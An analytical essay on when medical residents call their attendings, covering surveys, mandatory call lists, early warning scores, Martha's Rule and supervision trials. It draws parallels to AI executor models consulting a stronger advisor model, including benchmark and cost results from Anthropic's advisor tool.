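What attendings say before going home does little to get residents to call. Loo and colleagues tested nine common end-of-day phrases. After "page me if you need me", about half of the residents said they would rarely or never call, and another 41% said they would call only sometimes. Residents have to decide for themselves what counts as need, much as a model told to "ask when unsure" has to choose its own threshold. Residents expected to call even less if the attending mentioned a dinner party or going to sleep.

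The attendings knew this. When asked how often residents would call after hearing each phrase, they gave much the same answers as the residents. So the attendings wanted more calls but used phrases they didn't expect to prompt calls. Loo and colleagues suggest that this may suit attendings, because the invitation meets the apparent requirements of supervision while sparing them interruptions.

Only one phrase significantly increased the number of calls that residents expected to make. In that phrase, the attending asked to be called about every admission and every major change in a patient's status, which makes both events checkpoints. The survey can't show how many more calls the phrase would produce on the wards, because it recorded only what residents thought they would do. It also took place in August, when many of them were new to their roles.

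Residents seldom get such clear instructions. Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2021), in *An act of performance*, interviewed 18 residents in Amsterdam, who said that supervisors very rarely discussed when to ask for help with them. The residents instead learned each supervisor's preferences from nurses and fellow residents. One called this knowledge the "supervisors' manual". Junior residents also asked nurses or colleagues whether a finding, such as an odd heart tracing, was abnormal enough to take to a supervisor, though the people they asked might not know how the supervisor would judge it.

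### Making the call: credibility and access

Some residents doubt their plan and think the attending ought to know, but still don't call. *Preserving Professional Credibility* examines how trainees make that decision. Researchers observed internal and emergency medicine teaching teams at three Canadian hospitals for 216 hours. They then held 36 long interviews, using video scenes to bring out considerations that people act on without putting into words.

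When deciding whether to ask a supervisor for help, trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it lay within their scope of practice. They also considered whether the supervisor was available and approachable, and how the request would reflect on them. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they built a case for the question's importance, waited for a good moment, made a plan before asking, or chose carefully whom to ask.

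Some of these habits probably help the patient. A resident who arrives with a plan has thought about the problem, and the attending can respond to something specific. Saving a question for a better moment is riskier, because the patient's condition can change while the resident waits.

In the decision rule, losing credibility adds to the burden of a call for the resident but not for the patient. Suppose an error is as bad as 20 calls. The resident should then call when less than 95% sure, so a resident who is 85% sure should call. If the resident also expects to lose credibility, and that loss is as bad as four more calls, the call seems as bad as five and the threshold falls to 75%. The resident then doesn't call, despite estimating the risk fairly and caring about the patient as much as before.

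The loss of credibility probably isn't the same for every call. Jansen and colleagues found that residents had particular difficulty asking small, non-urgent questions, such as those about a slightly abnormal laboratory result. They recognised that asking was generally better for the patient, but felt expected to manage such things alone. In *What can be done to ease the transition*, a newly promoted paediatric trainee described feeling ashamed to ask a consultant to come in, because people did so only for "something absolutely dire". Worry about credibility may therefore suppress early calls most, when the signs are slight and there is still time to change course.

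The review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* reports that an intolerant or preoccupied supervisor discourages trainees from asking for help, but perhaps only when the need to call isn't clear-cut.

Trainees feel pressure to manage alone for reasons beyond fear of a particular supervisor. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* attributes this pressure to their wish to see themselves as doctors, a group they regard as autonomous high achievers, and to heavy workloads and constant evaluation. It reports the same 216 hours of observation and the same number of long interviews as the study of credibility, so the two probably use the same fieldwork and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

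Later studies in other countries found similar concerns. Some of the Amsterdam residents avoided the term "help-seeking" or said that they never asked for help, so Jansen and colleagues began by asking about "checking" and "consulting". One resident said that asking for help from people who also assess you "immediately creates a risk". The senior residents feared a reputation for indecisiveness, which one of them expected to last. *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* reports that junior residents feared losing their chance of a specialty training post, and that some had experienced supervisors gossiping about residents' performance.

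Such fears are sometimes justified. In *Exploring Teamwork Challenges Perceived by International Medical Graduates in Emergency Medicine Residency*, one resident was criticised in evaluations for repeatedly asking for help. Other residents in the study asked "a lot" because they feared making a mistake. *With a grain of salt?* describes Australian general practice trainees who sought help with decisions that patients or colleagues might criticise, apparently to protect themselves. Concern for reputation can therefore lead to unnecessary calls as well as missed ones.

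Failing to ask can also be embarrassing. For *First-year residents’ experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*, Gilani, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2026) shadowed 20 new doctors at five Norwegian hospitals and interviewed them after their shifts. One doctor had put a cast on a broken upper arm after only a brief instruction to place it high. At the next morning meeting, the orthopaedic surgeons laughed at it because it was much too low.

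Interviews like these show what residents take into account, but not how often each consideration stops a call. They also depend on what residents are willing to admit. Residents in Amsterdam said that not asking for help had never interfered with safe care. Jansen and colleagues question this, citing earlier research in which uncertain residents didn't seek help and patients' treatment could be delayed.

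The interviews appear to conflict with the accounts of the Harvard residents, who reported no barriers to calling. Surgical residents may differ from those in internal medicine, but how the question was asked may also matter. It is more comfortable to say that a call was unnecessary than to admit being afraid to make it, and residents who dread a call may persuade themselves that they don't need it. MDedge's *Explicit guidelines improve resident attending communication* covers a later talk on the Harvard hospitals, given after new guidelines had made missed calls rare. The speaker said residents had failed to call earlier because they thought a call unnecessary or "felt unempowered" to make one. Some of the 61 events in which residents saw no need for a call may therefore have involved reluctance as well as misjudgement.

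Distance is another, more practical obstacle. *Barriers to Accessing Nighttime Supervisors* (Catalanotti, O'Connor and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 20,744 internal medicine residents, 84% of those who took a national examination in 2017. In hospitals without nocturnists (attendings who work there overnight), 51.6% of residents met at least one barrier to reaching a supervisor always or most of the time, compared with 28.2% in hospitals with nocturnists.

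In hospitals without nocturnists, the most common barrier to calling was the attending's absence, which 30.4% of residents reported always or most of the time. In hospitals with nocturnists, it was the resident's own wish to make decisions, at 15.7%. The two groups of hospitals may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. The survey asked about barriers and did not count the calls residents failed to make, and residents who see no reason to call may never notice a barrier.

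Having an attending in the building doesn't remove every barrier to calling, since more than a quarter of residents with nocturnists still met one regularly. Gilani and colleagues found that shame kept some residents from asking even when a senior doctor was available. Working with unfamiliar seniors could also make it harder to admit uncertainty, both at the large urban hospital, where many doctors rotated through, and at small rural ones that relied on substitutes. The largest emergency department always had senior physicians on site, but they could be operating, busy with a trauma team or asleep at night. When a senior was free, asking could be very quick. One resident who was unsure about an X-ray showed it to a senior and had an answer "in two seconds".

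*Asking for help* (2009) used records of what residents did instead of asking what they would do. A Boston hospital offered them expert supervision at any hour for two procedures, placing a catheter in a large vein and draining fluid from around a lung. The residency programme recommended the service but did not require it. Over nine months, 69 residents logged 191 procedures and used the service for 79 of them. An attending or a fellow (a physician in more advanced training) informally supervised another 27, and the remaining 85 had neither kind of supervision.

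The residents responded to some kinds of risk. Their odds of using the service were about twice as high for patients with at least three other illnesses. But first-year residents used it for 41% of their procedures, about the same share as third-year residents (45%). The first-year residents may have wanted to prove themselves, or more senior residents may have been supervising them.

Urgency had the opposite effect from illness. Residents used the service for 32 of 54 elective procedures (59%), but only 42 of 120 urgent ones (35%) and 5 of 17 emergencies (29%). The records can't show whether residents were overconfident or reasonably decided that waiting for a supervisor might harm the patient, so an unsupervised procedure isn't necessarily a missed call. From 2005, the hospital required residents to use the service for all bedside procedures and staffed it around the clock.

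## Hospital call lists, warning scores and closer supervision

After learning how many critical events were never reported to an attending, the chiefs of surgery at the four Harvard hospitals drew up a list of events after which a resident must call the attending, at any hour and whatever the resident thinks of the case. They did this instead of trying to improve residents' judgment about when to call. *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues, 2011) compared missed calls before and after the change.

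### A list of events that require a call

Most entries on the list are checkpoints. The ones MDedge describes include emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation (putting a tube into the windpipe to help a patient breathe). They also include admission, discharge, a transfer into or out of intensive care, and an unplanned blood transfusion. Many of these wouldn't worry a resident. In Landro's *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors* (2016), Douglas Smink, who led the surgical residency programme at one of the hospitals, explains such entries with the example of a transfusion, which a resident might feel able to handle but which can be a sign of complications or lead to them.

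Two entries depend on someone's judgement. The first requires a resident to call when concerned about a patient or, in CRICO's (2021) wording, when a situation "feels more complicated than the trainee can manage". This is still self-triggered escalation, but the call is mandatory. The second requires a resident to call if a nurse or another physician asks for the attending, and CRICO's version gives the patient the same right. A nurse who disagrees with the resident's plan can therefore trigger a call without first persuading the resident.

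The rules also require residents to report critical changes, generally within an hour of evaluating the patient, and to get the attending's approval for a discharge or a transfer out of intensive care. Some lists grade the calls by urgency. Penn Medicine's *housestaff escalation protocol* separates events that require immediate notification from those that require timely notification. Silverman and colleagues used their survey of surgeons to list ten circumstances in which the resident must speak to the attending directly and eight more in which a message is enough. A message takes less of the attending's time than a conversation, so it makes sense for events that seldom need a quick decision.

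The four hospitals put their list on a pocket card, taught it and sent periodic reminders. They also tried to make residents less reluctant to call. Landro reports that the chiefs told residents it was fine to call even when the call seemed dumb, and told attendings not to "bite anybody's head off". CRICO describes the card's main message as "if you have to check the card, call the attending", so residents who were unsure whether the rule applied were meant to call.

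A compulsory call is also weaker evidence that the resident lacks ability, because confident residents have to make it too. In the earlier example, a rule that removes the expected loss of credibility would raise the resident's calling threshold from 75% back to 95%. One first-year resident told Landro about paging an attending directly after a scan suggested a perforated organ. It was a false alarm, but the resident had no qualms about calling.

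### How much of the improvement came from the list

Missed calls fell from 26 of 80 critical events (33%) to 1 of 47 (2%). The numbers are small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The true new rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, though, which is still a third of the old rate.

Attendings changed the patient's treatment in about a third of the cases where contact took place, as they had in the baseline study. If that share describes the calls made under the new rules, it suggests that the added calls were about as useful as the old ones. If residents had already been calling in every case where the attending would have changed the treatment, the added calls would have led to no changes, and the share would have fallen to about 23%. But this is weak evidence of how well residents had been choosing when to call, because with 46 calls the two possibilities differ by only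 about five treatment changes.

The study had no control group. Surgeons at these hospitals had just learned that residents were handling a third of critical events without them, and that alone could have changed habits. The hospitals also introduced the list, the teaching, the reminders and the chiefs' instructions to attendings all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. This matters to developers because only some of these measures have a counterpart in software.

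Another weakness is that the baseline figures came from residents' own accounts. If the repeat audits also relied on their accounts, residents who had broken the new rule had a reason not to report it. I still think most of the drop is probably real, since residents would have had to leave out well over a dozen missed calls to explain it.

The improvement was smaller where the new policy required more effort from attendings. A weekend visit can take much of the day, whereas a phone call takes a few minutes. The share of weekend patients whom no attending had visited for more than 24 hours fell from 61% to 33%.

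Arriaga and colleagues measured communication, not harm to patients, as Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Across Professions* (2011) points out. It adds that safety specialists usually regard policy changes as a weak intervention. The near disappearance of missed calls is therefore surprising. An editorial described in AHRQ PSNet's *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* (2017) stressed the value of simply setting clear and explicit expectations.

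### Calling at night

A similar list at Tufts Medical Center in Boston had no clear effect on the number of calls (Babroudi, Mohanty and colleagues, 2023, *Development and Implementation of an Escalation Protocol for Internal Medicine Trainees*). Supervising physicians there were at home overnight, and residents paged them when needed. The list specified when a first-year resident (an intern) must examine a patient in person, when to involve a more senior resident, and when to page the supervising physician. Residents carried it on a plastic card behind their identity badge.

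Soon after the protocol began, 82% of the residents who answered a survey said they used it at least sometimes. Yet the calls residents reported making to supervising physicians rose only from 9.0 to 9.7 per 100 patients. If Tufts residents had been failing to make a third of necessary calls and the protocol had corrected this, the rate would have risen to about 13.

The count may have missed a real increase. It came from surveys that residents filled in after each night shift, and the response rate fell from 89% to 63%. The surveys covered February and December 2020, and the pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital. The total number of calls is also a poor measure of missed calls, because it can stay the same while residents make more of the calls that matter and fewer of the others. The share of supervising physicians who wished they had received a call fell from 22% to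 10%, but that is a change from about four of 18 physicians to two of 21.

Babroudi and colleagues also report that interns became less afraid of calling. Between December 2020 and August 2021, the share afraid of waking the supervising physician fell from 44% to 21%, and the share afraid of criticism fell from 19% to 5%. Only 16 interns answered the December survey, so 19% is three people. New interns had started by August, so the two surveys covered different groups, and neither survey took place before the protocol began.

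*Effects of increased overnight supervision on resident education, decision‐making, and autonomy* (2012) surveyed residents about night shifts before and after their hospital hired a nocturnist (an overnight attending). Whether or not a resident called, the nocturnist had to see each new intensive-care patient at the bedside within two hours and discuss new patients who were slightly less sick with the resident within six hours.

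Residents rated how often they contacted an attending, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Once a nocturnist was there, the average rose from 2.5 to 3.3 for patients suffering an adverse event. It rose from 1.5 to 2.4 before starting drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, so many residents still started them without calling. Some of the new calls probably replaced conversations with colleagues, since residents consulted the on-call resident less often.

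They also rated possible reasons for not calling, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Reason for not calling an attending | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No defined attending to contact | 2.97 | 1.96 |
| Fear of waking an attending | 3.26 | 2.72 |
| Would rather make the decision alone | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Fear of revealing gaps in knowledge | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| The call will not change the patient's outcome | 3.26 | 3.21 |

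Having an attending in the building made calling easier, but residents were just as worried about looking ignorant and just as likely to think the call would be useless. The belief that calling is useless is the hardest problem for self-triggered escalation, because a resident who holds it sees no reason to call even when calling is easy. Only about half of the residents responded, and many were recalling night shifts from the previous year, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

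### Scores computed from vital signs

A call list depends on someone recognising that a listed event has happened. An early warning score replaces part of that judgement with arithmetic. Staff measure a patient's vital signs, score each one by how abnormal it is, and add up the points. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) uses breathing rate, oxygen saturation, whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, explain that the electronic record usually calculates the total and that a score of 7 or more warrants calling a rapid response team, a group of emergency specialists who come to the bedside.

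Suppose a patient is alert and breathing ordinary air, each of which scores 0 points. A breathing rate of 22 a minute scores 2, an oxygen saturation of 93% scores 2, a heart rate of 115 scores 2, a temperature of 38.4 °C scores 1 and a systolic blood pressure of 105 scores 1, for a total of 8. The total is useful because moderate changes in several signs at once can indicate serious illness, and a busy nurse who considered each reading separately might not worry.

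The warning score resembles the controllers that monitor an agent's run for errors or repeated actions. It doesn't depend on how confident the staff are, but it can detect only what its inputs reflect. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that experts chose the inputs of NEWS2, the version used across England, from clinical experience, and that the inputs don't include age, frailty or laboratory results.

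Warning scores leave much to human judgement. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* records 151 escalations that a researcher observed while shadowing staff at two English hospital trusts for 105 hours. Most were by nurses to doctors or to other nurses. A warning score prompted 74 of the escalations, and the other 77 began with something else, most often bleeding, infection or chest pain. In 66 cases, the patient's score was 3 or lower. Staff found these calls harder to make because they had to persuade a colleague that a patient with a low score was in danger.

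Observers can't see the calls that staff fail to make, and only two of the 38 observation sessions were at night. Even so, a hospital that relied on the score alone would have missed about half of the calls in this study. One of the trusts was testing a formal "nurse concern" criterion alongside the score, similar to the entry for a trainee's concern on the Harvard card.

### Why staff don't act on a high score

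In most hospitals, a nurse sees the score and is supposed to call for help, so the trigger is external but a person can still ignore it. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries to find out why staff don't always call. They cite one study of serious adverse events in which staff had strictly followed the escalation protocol in only 8% of cases.

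Ten of the 18 studies included only nurses, and nurses made up a large share of the participants in most of the others. A nurse usually has less authority over treatment than a resident and may have to bypass a ward doctor to reach the emergency team. The nurses' reasons for not calling are still familiar. Some were confident they had the patient under control, while others doubted their own judgement, feared looking stupid or expected a reprimand.

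The response to earlier calls strongly affected whether nurses called again. Members of emergency teams sometimes asked why the nurse had called or complained that the call was unnecessary, and nurses who had met this response became reluctant to call. Ward doctors sometimes objected that the patient was theirs. A rule that requires the call gives the nurse some protection, but it doesn't control how the supervisor responds.

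*Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* (Flenady, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 nurses and 10 doctors in Queensland. One nurse said that a score gave staff the confidence to insist that a doctor come immediately, but a doctor complained that everyone gets called "for no reason just to modify a number". The paper also cites interviews with 83 clinicians who had been involved in failures to call. Their most common explanation was that they thought the situation was under control on the ward. The Harvard residents had given a similar explanation for their missed calls.

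Hospitals could have the software notify the emergency team directly instead of leaving the decision to the nurse. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues for this by comparing hospitals with industries that have very good safety records. In hospitals, it argues, rescuing a patient mostly depends on one person at the bedside raising the alarm, whereas those industries add a second route so that a single failure doesn't bring down the whole system. However, automatic calls also send every false alarm to the emergency team.

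### False alarms

Some patients trigger the score all the time. A person with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen level that would be alarming in most people. Doctors can adjust the limits for these patients, but O'Neill and colleagues report that they rarely do, so staff either make repeated calls or learn to ignore the score. Flenady and colleagues describe a loop in which the emergency team examines the patient, finds nothing new and leaves without changing the limits. The score is the same at the next observations, so the protocol requires another call.

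The second most common type of escalation in the English observation study was "informative", meaning that a nurse reports a raised score because the rule requires it, despite having little concern about the patient. Such a call can still be useful, since the nurse might be wrong, but the study suggests that hospitals would benefit from fewer of them.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. Because of it, a more sensitive trigger can lead staff to rescue fewer patients. Take an invented ward of 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. With a high threshold, the alarm catches 16 of the 20 and also goes off for 98 of the other 980, so 14% of alarms are real. With a lower threshold, it catches 18 but goes off falsely for 196, so only 8% are real. If staff respond to 90% of alarms with the high threshold and 70% with the lower one, they reach about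 14 deteriorating patients in the first case and 13 in the second, even though the lower threshold detects more.

The simple decision rule treats each call separately and gives it a fixed penalty, so it leaves out this effect. When false alarms make the supervisor less attentive, an unnecessary call also lowers the value of later ones. Unlike a stronger language model, a person supervising several agents may well become irritated by repeated pointless requests and start approving them unread.

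### Whether more calls improve outcomes

Hospitals have shown that they can increase the number of calls, but it has been much harder to show that patients do better as a result.

The best-known test, the 2005 MERIT study, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce an emergency team that staff could call when a patient met set criteria or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 with the team and 5.9 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

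This result doesn't show that calls are useless, because staff only partly followed the policy being tested. They called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The extra calls may also have come too late, or been for patients the ward could have treated without the team.

Evidence on warning scores has the same weakness. The review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found 20 studies and low-certainty evidence, from uncontrolled before-and-after studies, that the scores reduce deaths in hospital. The one cluster-randomised trial, which assigned whole groups of patients to care with or without the score, showed no improvement, and neither did the non-randomised studies with comparison groups. In surgical patients, *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome* reports lower mortality in three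 of eight studies and a high risk of bias throughout. An overview of earlier reviews, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, also found mixed results for mortality and no clear fall in unplanned intensive-care admissions in randomised studies.

This pattern bears on the Harvard result, which also comes from an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. The problem is smaller for the study's main outcome, missed calls, because a new rule about calling affects calls much more directly than it affects deaths. But the fall in missed calls isn't good evidence that deaths fell.

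Some reports on automated alerts are encouraging. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* describes a hospital system where emergency calls rose from year to year while cardiac arrests fell by 3.4 a year, though other improvements in care could also have caused the fall. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* says that hundreds of hospitals use one commercial prediction model, although few rigorous studies have tested such tools. It cites a review that found only one trial randomising individual patients, and that trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

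The same study also used the alert's threshold as a substitute for randomisation. Patients just above the threshold are about as sick as those just below it, but only those above it set off the alert. The rate of serious events was about 10 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold, with a wide margin of error. The study counted calls to the emergency team as serious events, along with cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care, because an earlier, smaller response should make such calls unnecessary. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, but it is one of the better pieces of evidence that a well-placed alert can help.

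Comparing patients who received more attention with those who received less would be misleading. In *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, Ede, Pickworth and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 390 patients with warning scores of 7 or more. The 50 who died had received better care overall than the 340 who survived. The patients who died were older and had more illnesses, and staff may also have worked harder on those who were obviously in danger. Logs of agent runs will mislead in the same way, because an executor that calls for help on its hardest tasks will seem to fail more often when it calls.

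### Calls from patients and families

Martha's Rule lets patients, families and staff in English hospitals request an urgent review from a separate clinical team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The National Health Service (NHS) introduced it after the death of Martha Mills, whose family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. In agent terms, it is an external trigger used by people who watch the executor's work closely and have information the executor may have dismissed.

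NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) and *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) give running totals. Subtracting the first set from the second gives the totals for January and February 2026, if NHS England hadn't revised the earlier figures.

| | September 2024 to December 2025 | January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,119 | 2,182 |
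| Calls per month | 632 | 1,091 |
| Calls that identified acute deterioration | 34% | 27% |
| Changes in treatment, as a share of calls | 19% | 19% |
| Potentially life-saving interventions, as a share of calls | 4.4% | 3.6% |

There were many more calls per month in the later period, partly because the programme had expanded to more hospitals. A smaller share of calls were for patients who were deteriorating, as one would expect if people were calling about less serious problems. But the share that led to a change in treatment didn't fall. It was still about one in five, so a call was worth making on average if the benefit of a change in treatment was more than about five times the burden of answering a call.

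NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports a total of 13,481 calls by the end of that month, with 72% coming through the route for families and carers. Clinical staff had not made most of these calls themselves, but they may have been about to act in some of those cases, and the figures can't show how the patients would have fared without a review. The interventions described as "potentially life-saving" were mainly transfers to more intensive care, and their number is not a count of lives saved. NHS England says a fuller national evaluation will follow.

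Staff also spend time on the calls where they find no deterioration. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse describes working for six years on a similar local service that typically received five to ten calls a month from people who were truly worried. Wider publicity brought calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants separate routes for those problems so that the line stays useful for its original purpose. The demand on staff may grow, because the scheme will reach every hospital emergency department and its waiting room by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

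### Supervision without a call

If neither residents nor rules reliably bring in the attending, the attending can simply be present. Finn and colleagues (2018) tested this on an internal medicine service over nine months, in a trial summarised by Ciarkowski. They compared having attendings join residents' morning rounds on patients already in the hospital with having them skip those rounds but remain available. Each of the 22 attendings worked both ways, in random order.

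The residents' teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending on rounds and 107.6 without, a 15% difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ciarkowski concludes that the attending's presence "does not improve patient safety", but the result doesn't support so strong a claim. The trial covered 1,259 patients, and its data are consistent with either a useful reduction in errors or none. Ciarkowski also notes that the trial took place at a single centre whose programme emphasises resident autonomy.

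The downside for residents was clearer. Interns spoke for 55 minutes on rounds when an attending joined them, compared with 64 minutes when one didn't. The share who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72% among interns and from 97% to 58% among more senior residents. All of the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they took part, compared with 80% when they didn't, so they saw more benefit than the error counts showed.

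Landro reports that many teachers worry about restricting what residents may do alone, because residents will soon have to practise without a supervisor. A language model doesn't lose practice when a stronger model makes the decision, unless its developer plans to train it on its own runs. The hospital argument for tolerating some missed calls therefore applies only partly to agents, and frequent calls to a stronger model are easier to justify on cost alone.

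Residents don't seem to experience every kind of supervision as a loss of autonomy. They rated their autonomy about the same before and after the nocturnist was in the building (4.35 and 4.45 out of 5). At Tufts, the share who feared losing autonomy fell from 18% to 7% as the protocol became established. In both hospitals, residents still did the first assessment and often proposed the plan, and the attending got involved when particular events occurred. In Finn and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the attending joined the discussion of every patient, including the many for whom the residents' plan was fine.

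## Anthropic's advisor tool: free choice, reminders and mandatory calls

The Harvard results can't separate the effect of the call list from that of the other measures. In software it is easier to change one thing and rerun the same tasks, and Anthropic has done some of this with its advisor tool, released in April 2026. It has measured how its models perform as executors when they choose when to call the advisor, when a message reminds them to call, and when their instructions require a call. Anthropic sells the tool and ran the tests itself, mostly on internal benchmarks, but this is still the best-measured case of the same executor tested with several triggers.

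### How a call starts and what it costs

The developer adds the advisor to the executor's list of tools, alongside tools such as web search and file editing. The executor controls only when to call the advisor. It can't attach a question, because nothing it writes in the call reaches the advisor. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the conversation so far and adds the reply to the executor's context, and the executor then continues.

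The tool's built-in description influences when the executor calls the advisor by encouraging calls near the start of complex tasks and when the executor runs into difficulty. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the executor tends to call before it settles on a plan, after repeated errors and shortly before it reports that the work is finished. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, no setting forces or limits these calls, so a user who wants more of them has to ask for them in the instructions.

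Later calls cost more because the advisor has to read a longer conversation. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The advisor typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including its reasoning, so a reply of 1,600 tokens costs 4 cents. Reading a conversation of 20,000 tokens early in the run would add 10 cents, for a total of 14 cents, while reading one of 100,000 tokens late in the run would add 50 cents, for a total of 54 cents.

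Developers can reduce both parts of this cost. Caching lets the advisor reuse its earlier reading of the conversation, and Anthropic estimates that this starts to reduce the cost at about the third call. On a hard reasoning benchmark, the advisor's replies averaged 4,200 to 5,900 tokens. Limiting them to 2,048 tokens made them about seven times shorter, with no detectable loss of quality. The test used only 40 tasks per setting, so it could have missed a small loss.

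The decision rule assumes that every call costs the same. If calls become more expensive during the run, the executor has a reason to call early, even though waiting would give it more evidence.

### What the launch results compare

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest executor, gained the most at launch. It answered 19.7% of the web-research questions in BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Anthropic ran 1,266 questions once each, so chance can't explain a difference this large. The comparison also has few confounds, because Haiku ran without extended reasoning in both conditions and didn't receive the prompt that Anthropic suggests for coding.

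Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% below Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. If that is a relative difference, Sonnet scored about 58%, and the advisor closed a little over half of the gap between Haiku and Sonnet. Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less per task than Sonnet.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, adding an Opus advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 points, or about eight more problems solved in each of five trials, and lowered its cost per task by 11.9%. But the two conditions also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone could reason at length before acting, while Sonnet with the advisor had this turned off and received the suggested coding prompt.

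Reasoning uses tokens, so turning it off could account for some or all of the saving. Turning it off would probably also lower the score, in which case the advisor contributed more than 2.7 points. The prompt could have improved the score independently of the advisor. The footnotes to the launch post disclose these differences, but the effect of each one can't be determined from the result.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line jobs, gives a cleaner comparison because extended reasoning was off in every run and neither executor received the coding prompt. Sonnet again scored higher with the advisor and cost less per task. This suggests that adding a second, more expensive model can lower the total cost if its advice saves the executor enough steps. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks the advisor tool offers the best value when it shortens the conversation and reduces the number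 of tool calls.

Newer models show a similar saving against the stronger model. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor comes within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the share of Fable's score at about 92%, with roughly one call per task. Sonnet 5's tokens cost a fifth as much as Fable 5's, but the saving is smaller than that difference would suggest, probably because Sonnet needs more steps to finish the same work. The comparison doesn't include Sonnet working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 92% Sonnet could have reached without help.

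These tests compare executors that have an advisor with executors that don't. They show that executors make some useful calls on their own initiative, but testing what triggers the calls would require giving every executor an advisor and changing only what prompts the call.

### Calls that executors don't make

When executors decide for themselves when to call the advisor, they tend to call it too rarely on coding tasks. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 calls it sparingly when following the built-in description. This suits research and lookup tasks, which need few calls, but lowers quality on coding tasks, where an early call is reliably worth its cost. Opus executors usually call about as often as they should.

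One likely reason is that coding mistakes often happen before any sign of difficulty, as with the invoice bug, whereas a web search that returns nothing useful is a visible failure.

Lehrburger, who works at Anthropic, tested free choice on a different kind of task, in which the executors handled claims for a fictional car insurer. They could approve a claim, deny it, send it to a human supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. Lehrburger ran each arrangement twice on ten claims with known right answers, with Opus 5 as the advisor.

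| Executor | Correct alone, out of 10 | Correct with advisor, out of 10 | Cost per claim alone | Cost per claim with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 and 4 | 9 and 7 | $0.019 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9 and 8 | 8 and 8 | $0.050 | $0.063 |

The advisor improved Haiku's results but not Sonnet's. Lehrburger reports that the executors were correct on the claims where they consulted the advisor, and that their errors were borderline cases they had decided without asking. For all eight errors made with the advisor available, the right verdict was to send the claim to the supervisor or the fraud unit.

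The costs give a rough idea of how often each executor called the advisor. The insurer's instructions and tool descriptions came to about 13,000 tokens, and having Opus read them added 6.5 cents to every call. A call with a typical reply cost at least 10 cents. Haiku's costs rose by about 9 cents per claim, which is consistent with a call on most claims. Sonnet's first run cost 25 cents more in total than its average run without the advisor, enough for two or three calls. Its second run cost no more than that average, so it must have called rarely, if at all.

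The advisor wasn't worth its cost here, even for Haiku. Sonnet 5 at medium effort without an advisor got all ten claims right in both runs for 5 cents per claim, less than half the cost of Haiku with the advisor. Anthropic's general guidance is that Haiku with an advisor should cost less than a larger executor, but that doesn't hold when tasks are short and the instructions are long.

Lehrburger recommends using an outside signal that is easy to check, such as the size of the payout or the fraud score, to decide when the executor must call, arguing that asking the executor to recognise hard cases "demands the very judgment it's missing". Outside signals can also miss hard cases. One claim that Sonnet got wrong had a fraud record that looked clean at first glance but included a note that someone needed to recalculate the score. A rule based on the recorded score could have let that claim through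 without a call.

Ten claims are too few to measure these effects well. Haiku's score without the advisor fell from seven to four between two identical runs. Lehrburger advises developers to use about 50 cases and at least five runs before choosing an arrangement for real work.

### A reminder at the second turn

In each turn, the executor writes a response and requests tools, and the developer's software then runs them and returns the results. If the executor hasn't called the advisor in its first turn, the software can add a short message before the second. In its version of the message, Anthropic points out that the executor hasn't consulted the advisor yet and suggests calling now if the task involves a design decision that isn't obvious or a possible failure that the executor hasn't ruled out.

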